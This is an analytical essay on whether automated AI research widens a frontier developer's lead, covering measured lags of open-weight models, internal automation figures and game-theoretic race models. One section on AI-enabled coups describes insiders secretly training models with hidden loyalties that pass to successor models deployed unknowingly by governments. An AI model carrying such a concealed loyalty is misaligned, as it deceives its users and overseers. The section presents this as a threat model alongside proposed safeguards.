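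Training a frontier model also takes time, often three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore adds a delay to the feedback loop, so a better model speeds up research only after its developer has built and tested it. During a three-month run, a leader that is four months ahead must still do research with its existing model, while its rival uses the time to get closer.

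Developers could use some efficiency gains to shorten training. If a method makes training 30 times as efficient, a developer could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs could fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they could fit into eight months. This assumes developers can keep shortening training without giving up too much of the improvement. Developers can also improve a finished model with further post-training, which takes less time than building a new one.

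### Leaks, departing staff and cheap imitation

A follower may not have to make all the leader's discoveries itself, since methods can reach it through publications, leaks and researchers who change jobs. If a useful method leaks after a month, the leader has done the work of discovering it but has it to itself for only a short time.

Automated research could make these leaks rarer and less useful. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know how the best models worked, and the leader could keep the most useful models for internal deployment. A leaked method would also become outdated sooner. If the leader's software becomes twice as good every year, it improves by about 19% in the three months a method might take to reach a rival. If it becomes twice as good every month, it improves eightfold in that time. But AI systems could also help rivals find and apply what has leaked,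 and anyone who stole the leader's model would gain far more than any departing employee could pass on.

Even without leaks, a follower can match a leader's model using less computing power than the leader needed. According to one estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds each year. A follower that reached the leader's level four months later would therefore need about 30% less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DeepSeek, which appeared to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less computing power for training.

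A follower that catches up with the leader's old model is still behind, because the leader has improved in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's own research adds a tenth of a doubling to its lead each month, and that the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The gap will settle at one doubling, where the follower closes as much each month as the leader adds, and the leader will remain twice as capable. If automated research lets the leader add half a doubling each month and copying gets no faster, the gap will settle at five doublings, which makes the leader 32 times as capable.

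If copying also becomes five times as fast, the gap will stay at one doubling. The leader's advantage therefore depends on whether AI systems speed up discovery more than imitation. None of the published models of automated research described above estimates this difference. Restrictions on access could affect the difference directly. If the leader adds half a doubling a month and restrictions cut the share of the gap that its rival closes each month from a tenth to a twentieth, the gap will settle at ten doublings instead of five.

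## Is the lead growing so far?

Public measurements do not show the lead clearly growing. Most put open-weight models between two and eight months behind the best closed ones, and the top closed developers keep overtaking one another. AI systems do a rising share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies measure this themselves, and their figures do not show whether this automation has increased their lead. Both also have stronger models that outsiders cannot test.

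In the growth model described above, the lead in months grows only if the leader has some advantage besides better software, such as more chips or a model that its rivals cannot use. Even then, it may grow slowly. If the leader's research runs 20% faster than a follower's, the follower needs 12 months to make improvements that took the leader 10 months, so it falls two months further behind in that time. Researchers would have to measure the lag to within about a month to notice that change within a year.

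### How researchers measure the lag

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matches an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests. The lag is the time from the day the public could first use the closed model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

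Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because another 29 days had passed.

A lag measured this way rises by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. If a developer released a model every 100 days, always 64 days behind, its lag would climb to 164 days just before each release and average 114. Trends are therefore easier to see by comparing the lag at each release. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows no steady rise. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

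Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and counts back to the last date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To test this, it randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. If the open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

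Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap (148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini), so under the first rule they can count as level. The choice of rule changes the average by two months, as much as a leader with 20% faster research would gain in a year.

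Mozilla calculates from METR's data that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the 4.4-month lag Mozilla found would disappear in about 11 months. That forecast is doubtful because Mozilla uses Claude Opus 4.6, which managed tasks of about 12 hours, to represent the most capable closed models. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours in METR's tests, near the limit of what METR could measure, so the comparison probably misses some of the closed developers' recent progress.

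The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured only cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model it tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of it, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

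Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, adds two narrower comparisons, one on cyberattack skills and one on working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | A broad index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | A broad index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
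| Mozilla | Length of tasks, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, with GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because researchers choose different dates and counting rules. An estimate made on the day of a strong release will be lower than an average over several months. Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, but Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 before then, so counting from the announcement would give a lower estimate.

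Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Epoch thinks their developers may work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. If so, estimates based on public benchmarks understate the lag.

Open-weight models may also be level with closed ones at one skill and well behind at another. According to Mozilla, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. In a comparison of professional work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was wider still when models had to find several facts scattered through a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro 41%. Mozilla warns that the models' developers ran most of these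 tests themselves.

### Months and index points

The lag in months is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score, and the gap in points is how much the leader has gained since then. One can therefore change without the other, particularly when the leader makes a sudden jump.

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which scored 60. This widened the gap to nine points but left the 3.4-month lag unchanged, because the lag was measured from GPT-5.4's release. Nobody could yet know how long open-weight developers would take to reach 60. By 1 September, on a slightly later version of the index, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model was three points behind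 the closed leader.

Epoch's gap in points also does not convert neatly into a lag in months. Epoch compares its average gap of eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, but its main estimate of the lag is only four months. The generous rule on ties accounts for two months of the difference. The figures also differ because other companies besides OpenAI released leading models, and because closed models did not improve at a steady rate.

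The change from seven points to eight is not evidence that the gap widened, because the size of a point can change. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about seven points and compared it to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. In Epoch's May 2026 table, those two models are less than three points apart.

### Has the lag been rising?

Epoch's estimate of the lead rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. This is consistent with a growing lead, but the one-month increase is smaller than the difference between the estimates from Epoch's two rules.

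AISI found that the gap has narrowed for cyberattacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind on its tests, compared with four to seven months for the models it tested in 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the general gap narrowing over two years to between four and eight months, although this relies on other organisations' data.

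The narrowing in cyber skills may not have lasted. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, including on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the evaluation but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months is also near the top of AISI's range, though the two organisations used different tests.

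In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between closed and open-weight models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did, sometimes with the help of distillation. They divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. They ran most of the tests themselves, using different tests for each era. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first leading closed model.

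This is good evidence that imitation has become faster, though it rests on three eras and on a choice of models that Cloutier and colleagues admit is subjective. It does not show that the leader's advantage has shrunk, because closed developers may have released several better models by the time an open-weight model matches the first model of an era. Suppose followers once took eight months to catch up and closed models doubled in capability every eight months. If both periods fell to four months, the leader would still be twice as capable as its followers.

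### Changes at the top

For Anthropic or OpenAI, the closest competitor is usually another closed developer. Epoch found that the top position changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the leader typically held it for about seven weeks (the median). If leading had already given a developer a large, lasting research advantage, first place should have changed much less often.

Some of these changes probably reflect measurement error. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December, scores 153.7. That 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty range of about ten points. Later steps were larger, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 156.6 in February and GPT-5.4 Pro reaching 157.7 in March, but their uncertainty ranges still overlap.

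Release timing can also change which company ranks first. If two equally good companies release models in alternate months, each may take first place with every release. A company whose unreleased model is the best can appear to be second until it releases that model. Still, the frequent changes show that no developer had a lead too large for its competitors to close with their next releases. They provide little evidence about the effects of automated research, because most of the period came before AI systems did much research on their own.

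### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Public tests can show that models have research skills without showing how much those skills speed up AI development. In one such test, CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks 15 months later. But Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show whether models speed up those companies' work.

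In its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders need an independent check before they rely on the exact figures. But some error in the ratings would not explain away such a large rise.

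If the index measured working time, and Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would run at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the speed. If its share rose steadily from February to August, the work it led would have given Anthropic at most about one extra month of research. These estimates leave out Claude's help with work that people lead, which may also be considerable. But they are consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

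Claude writes a much higher share of Anthropic's code, about 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But human review of that code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, so the share of code written by AI can overstate AI's effect on research.

In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material and found that the survey had too few respondents, questions that were too coarse, and wording that could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

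If nobody in a survey of 15 people thought a model could replace a researcher, as many as 18% of all staff could still think so, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before then. This objection matters most for the lead, because a developer could pull ahead through partial automation alone. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, along with other measures that would give earlier warning.

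OpenAI said in September 2026, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. The system may therefore save researchers much time, but less than the name suggests.

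*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is an outside test of harder research. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not simply have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's account that its models help more with engineering than with research judgment.

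The engineers' reports discussed above, which Cunningham and colleagues used, can help relate these claims to the gap between developers. If a 16-point gain on Epoch's index made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, and each point multiplied productivity by the same factor, an eight-point advantage would make them twice as productive. A follower eight points behind that used only its own model would then have been at a severe engineering disadvantage, and its lag should probably have begun to grow noticeably.

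Several things could explain why the lead has not grown. The engineers may have overestimated their gains, or faster engineering may do little to speed up the rest of research. Followers may also have kept up by using their rivals' models and copying their methods. The public data is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Faster progress at OpenAI

OpenAI published another internal measurement in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare how well their pretrained models predict text. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p,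 and a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

GPT-4 had a prediction loss of about 0.91, where lower is better. A later model had a loss of about 0.76, around the point where OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%. OpenAI associates this seemingly modest improvement with a large change in what its models can do.

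Progress on this measure sped up sharply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. By OpenAI's account, the feedback loop has begun, since AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

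The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of data. The measure also leaves out post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable.

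Log-perplexity could in principle measure one developer's lead over another before they release their models, but Hindustan Times notes that other companies' figures are not available. Even if they were, the scores might not be comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, which outsiders had not seen. A comparison of released models would miss that gap.

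In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that these models were far more powerful than the released ones and that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. An Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and produced it with an unreleased version of Claude. Mills does not name her sources or give test scores, so her report shows that a gap between released and unreleased models probably exists, but not how many months it amounts to.

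OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold models back for safety reasons even if doing so hurt the company.

Such delays can make the public lag misleading. The real lag equals the public lag plus the leader's delay between finishing a model and releasing it, minus the follower's delay. Suppose Anthropic had waited 60 days to release Fable 5.1 after finishing it, and Moonshot had waited 20 days to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's public lag was 64 days, so its real lag would have been 64 + 60 − 20 = 104 days.

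If Anthropic had instead held Fable 5.1 for 120 days, with everything else the same, Kimi would have matched it four days after its release. That would have cut the public lag from 64 days, although Moonshot would still have been 104 days behind.

Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because closed developers do not always release their best models, and Raschka makes a similar point. The error will grow if developers hold their models back for longer. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, open-weight models could match every closed model the public can test while the real lead kept growing.

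## Is a wide lead safer than a close race?

A wide lead gives a developer time to work on safety without losing first place, but nothing forces it to use the time that way. The lead also gives it power over everyone else. In most formal models of AI races, more competitors mean more danger. The results are much less clear on whether a developer far ahead would slow down, and the models mostly leave out what it might do with a working AI system that nobody could match.

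### Time for safety work

Some safety work may have to wait until a system is nearly finished. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines a developer that has a fully working advanced AI system but needs six more months to design, build and test a way to control it. If the nearest rival is four months behind and keeps going, it will have an equally capable system two months before the developer finishes. If the rival is ten months behind, the developer finishes with four months to spare.

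Safety measures may also make a system less useful. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. A developer with a wide lead could use the slow version while it looked for a better method, but a developer in a close race would probably fall behind if it did so.

No developer seems to have a six-month lead over its closest rival in released models, since the typical leader has held first place for only about seven weeks. The lead may be longer if unreleased models are counted.

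### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions hold it back, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

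A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care which team succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. Each team then values the other's success at 0.4. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.1, and the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.7. Winning would be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, compared with only 0.4 for letting the leader win, so the follower would cut its precautions and win.

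The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.5, where the follower no longer gains by beating it. The leader's score is then 0.4, and the follower would have to lower its safety to about 0.2 to win, which would be worth 0.2 to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the leader succeeds half the time and the follower values that success at 0.4. The leader wins the race, with a 50% chance of disaster.

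If Δ is the gap in capability, the follower is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader's safety is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If the gap were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the leader's safety would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise to 75%. With a gap of 0.6 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk across the teams' possible capabilities, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, the teams differ more in capability, so cutting precautions does less to change who wins.

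The risk depends on what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same level of safety, s. A team that lowered its safety by a small amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the change adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, εes/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(en). With two teams, enmity of 0.6 and µ at 1, safety is 0.83 and the chance of disaster is 17%.

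Putting other numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.6, µ = 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Five teams, otherwise the same | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.6, µ = 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, this happens because a larger field makes a close second more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

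Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in all four rows. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, and it would suggest that developers should keep their progress secret. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot watch and respond to one another, as real developers can.

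A more important assumption for the question of a wide lead is that teams gain nothing by being further ahead than they need to be to win. A team with spare capability therefore uses it for safety. A real company could instead use it to earn more money or to get further ahead. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. A leader that wrongly thought its system was safe could win by a wide margin and still cause a disaster.

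The final assumption is that the strongest team always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a model of two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium. If both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its advantage and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. When Δ equals σ, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time. If the uncertainty doubles with the same advantage, that falls to 62%. A leader that is less sure of winning has less room for precautions that slow it down.

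### Openness and the width of the lead

A leader that publishes its code and research gives up some of its lead. Bostrom argues that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the frontier. A leader that paused would then lose first place. With enough developers near the frontier, at least one would probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

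Openness also benefits safety by making it less likely that one small group will keep the gains from advanced AI for itself, which was one of the reasons Elon Musk gave in 2015 for founding OpenAI. It also lets outsiders examine the work. Bostrom suspects that this scrutiny helps safety more than capability, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their systems can do but can easily fool themselves about how safe they are.

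Rivals who expect to share in the benefits also have less reason to race. In the two-team model, openness can reduce both the gap and the enmity. If it halved both in the earlier example, to a gap of 0.15 and enmity of 0.3, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Openness would make the race safer only if it reduced enmity by a larger proportion than it reduced the gap.

Bostrom thinks developers should share safety methods, as long as these do not reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He is more worried about openness in code and science, at least in the final stages before very advanced AI. A developer could share its work early on and stop later, but rivals would then have little reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits.

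He also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. If developers all built on the same published design, their systems might share the same flaw.

The economist Li Gan reaches a more favourable conclusion about openness in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes all its capability findings at once. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer wins customers from rivals. Each developer also takes full account of the danger it adds, because its research moves everyone forward together. In Gan's model, the developers then slow to the pace that would maximise their joint profits.

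Gan assumes that no developer has the private lead that worries Bostrom. He admits that real releases come late, that developers keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. Open-weight developers usually withhold their data and full training recipe, so today's releases are far from Gan's ideal. Bostrom's warning therefore seems closer to what more openness would do in practice.

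### Power that nobody can match

A wide lead can be dangerous even if the leader's systems work perfectly, because the people who control those systems may use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how this could happen.

Someone who wants to take over a country today needs the help of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group would no longer need so many people to cooperate.

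The group would still need systems that obeyed it. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to follow his or her orders. People inside an AI company could instead train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve its customers. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty, and the government might put the later models into its armed forces without knowing about it.

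A few of the leading developer's staff could set a huge number of copies of its AI to work on planning, cyberattacks, persuasion or new weapons. If nobody else had comparable systems, other companies and government agencies would be less able to notice or resist what they were doing.

This last step depends most directly on the lead. A head of state might be able to build a loyal AI army with models that several companies sell. Hidden loyalties don't strictly require a lead either, but they're easier to find when others have models good enough to look for them.

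The danger of a wide lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead always gives a developer six months for safety work, but the faster capability doubles, the more powerful that lead makes the developer relative to its rival. A lead that would be harmless when progress is slow could therefore be decisive once AI research is automated, which is also when developers might most need time for safety.

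In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified, but spreading the power has its own dangers. Bostrom gives the example of a cheap engineered microorganism that could devastate the natural environment and would be extremely expensive to defend against. The chance that someone would release it rises with the number of independent groups that could make it. Fewer powerful developers might also find it easier to agree on limits.

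A leader could reduce the risk of a coup without helping its competitors build better models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outside checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, limits on how insiders use the strongest systems, and access for more than one institution. Those institutions could include courts, legislatures and independent testers, so the risk of a coup is a weaker reason to help rivals improve their models than it first appears.

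### What would make a leader slow down?

Both sides of the argument depend on how the leader would use its time. In Gan's model, a leader with no competitor would slow down. The model covers a period in which AI systems go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Slower capability research leaves more time for safety research but delays the reward.

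| Developers | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan fitted his model to figures for three racing developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's results are not forecasts.

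When three developers are racing, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by at least 8.3 percentage points. About 0.25 points of this threshold come from each developer's preference for earlier rewards, 0.5 from each counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the better chance of winning customers by moving sooner. For a single developer, only the 0.25 points remain, as under the common rule, so it would choose the slow path.

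This strongly supports a wide lead if the lead is so wide that no rival matters. But even then, the developer considers only its own potential losses, not everyone else's. Gan's 6% is the level of risk that is best for the industry, and the public might want a much lower one. Gan also assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the period. A real leader would give up revenue by waiting and have to explain this to its investors.

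In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which the leader has a reason to keep going even when it is well ahead. Two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the best model is more capable than safety research can handle, a disaster can happen and end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

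Whether the companies race depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would occur if they raced. Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never did. Between these values, both racing and a safe pace are stable.

In one of their examples, a leader with a small advantage either races or slows down, depending on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In this example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it lets the follower catch up, and both then advance safely. If it expects the follower to race on, it races too, because racing would earn it 0.3448 and slowing down 0.3396.

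To slow down, the leader must also believe that waiting will help. Fudenberg and Koh find that if safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because the wait would be long and the existing model would remain dangerous in the meantime. In Gan's analysis, developers would not slow down at all if safety research produced no new knowledge.

Safety help can therefore encourage a leader to slow down if it speeds up safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard could sustain a safe pace. Gan finds that developers would respond to the help by moving faster, which offsets some of the benefit. In his model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the three developers kept the same pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

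Companies must also be able to see whether their rivals are slowing down. When companies in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can hide new models for a time, each can gain a larger advantage before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, the safe pace survives only if the delay is short enough. This is a reason against keeping progress secret, which one might take *Racing to the Precipice* to recommend. Fudenberg and Koh's finding is the better guide here because their companies can respond to what they learn, as real developers do. Their finding also makes the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI more worrying.

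Even a leader that wants to be careful may misjudge the danger. An outside reviewer can catch mistakes, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows. A close rival is a poor substitute because it has a commercial reason to exaggerate the leader's faults and hide its own.

A wide lead may also make the follower less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game was simplified, so the result may not carry over to companies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such recklessness does harm only if the follower wins. But if a weaker AI system can also cause a disaster, as in Gan's model, a reckless follower is dangerous even when the leader is careful.

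### Leads between companies and between countries

A country can have a wide lead while its companies are in a close race. Suppose the best American developer is one month ahead of another American developer and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the leading developer paused alone, it would lose first place after a month. If the American government made both companies pause, the country would keep its lead for eight months. A country can therefore use its lead to work on safety only if its companies act together or its government intervenes.

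The difference also affects whom a developer should help. If the leading American company helps an American rival, the domestic race gets closer, but the American lead over China shrinks only if the help reaches China. Anthropic's argument that democracies should stay ahead therefore does not by itself justify refusing to help other American companies.

Losing may also be worse for a country, which might lose its independence, than for a company, which loses customers. In the two-team model, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3, but faces a 67% chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9. Countries may therefore need a wider gap than companies to be equally safe, although the quarrel between OpenAI and Elon Musk shows that companies can be bitter enemies too.

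A government can inspect a leading company, fine it or order it to stop, but no authority can reliably do this to a powerful state. If such a state's government controls the leading AI systems, the main protection is its own courts, elections and officials, which a coup would try to bypass. A democracy's lead is safer than a dictatorship's only while these institutions work.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common argument that a country must race because racing is the better choice whatever its opponent does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The disagreement is partly about whether the opponent would respond to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that this depends on the level of risk. At low risk the opponent races anyway, while at intermediate risk its choice can depend on what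 it expects its rival to do. They think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

Models of national races often leave out companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two evenly matched players, a description it applies to the United States and China, so it cannot show what a national lead would change. It acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be involved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could compete at today's frontier, but a leader that watched only its main rival might miss a less careful programme elsewhere.

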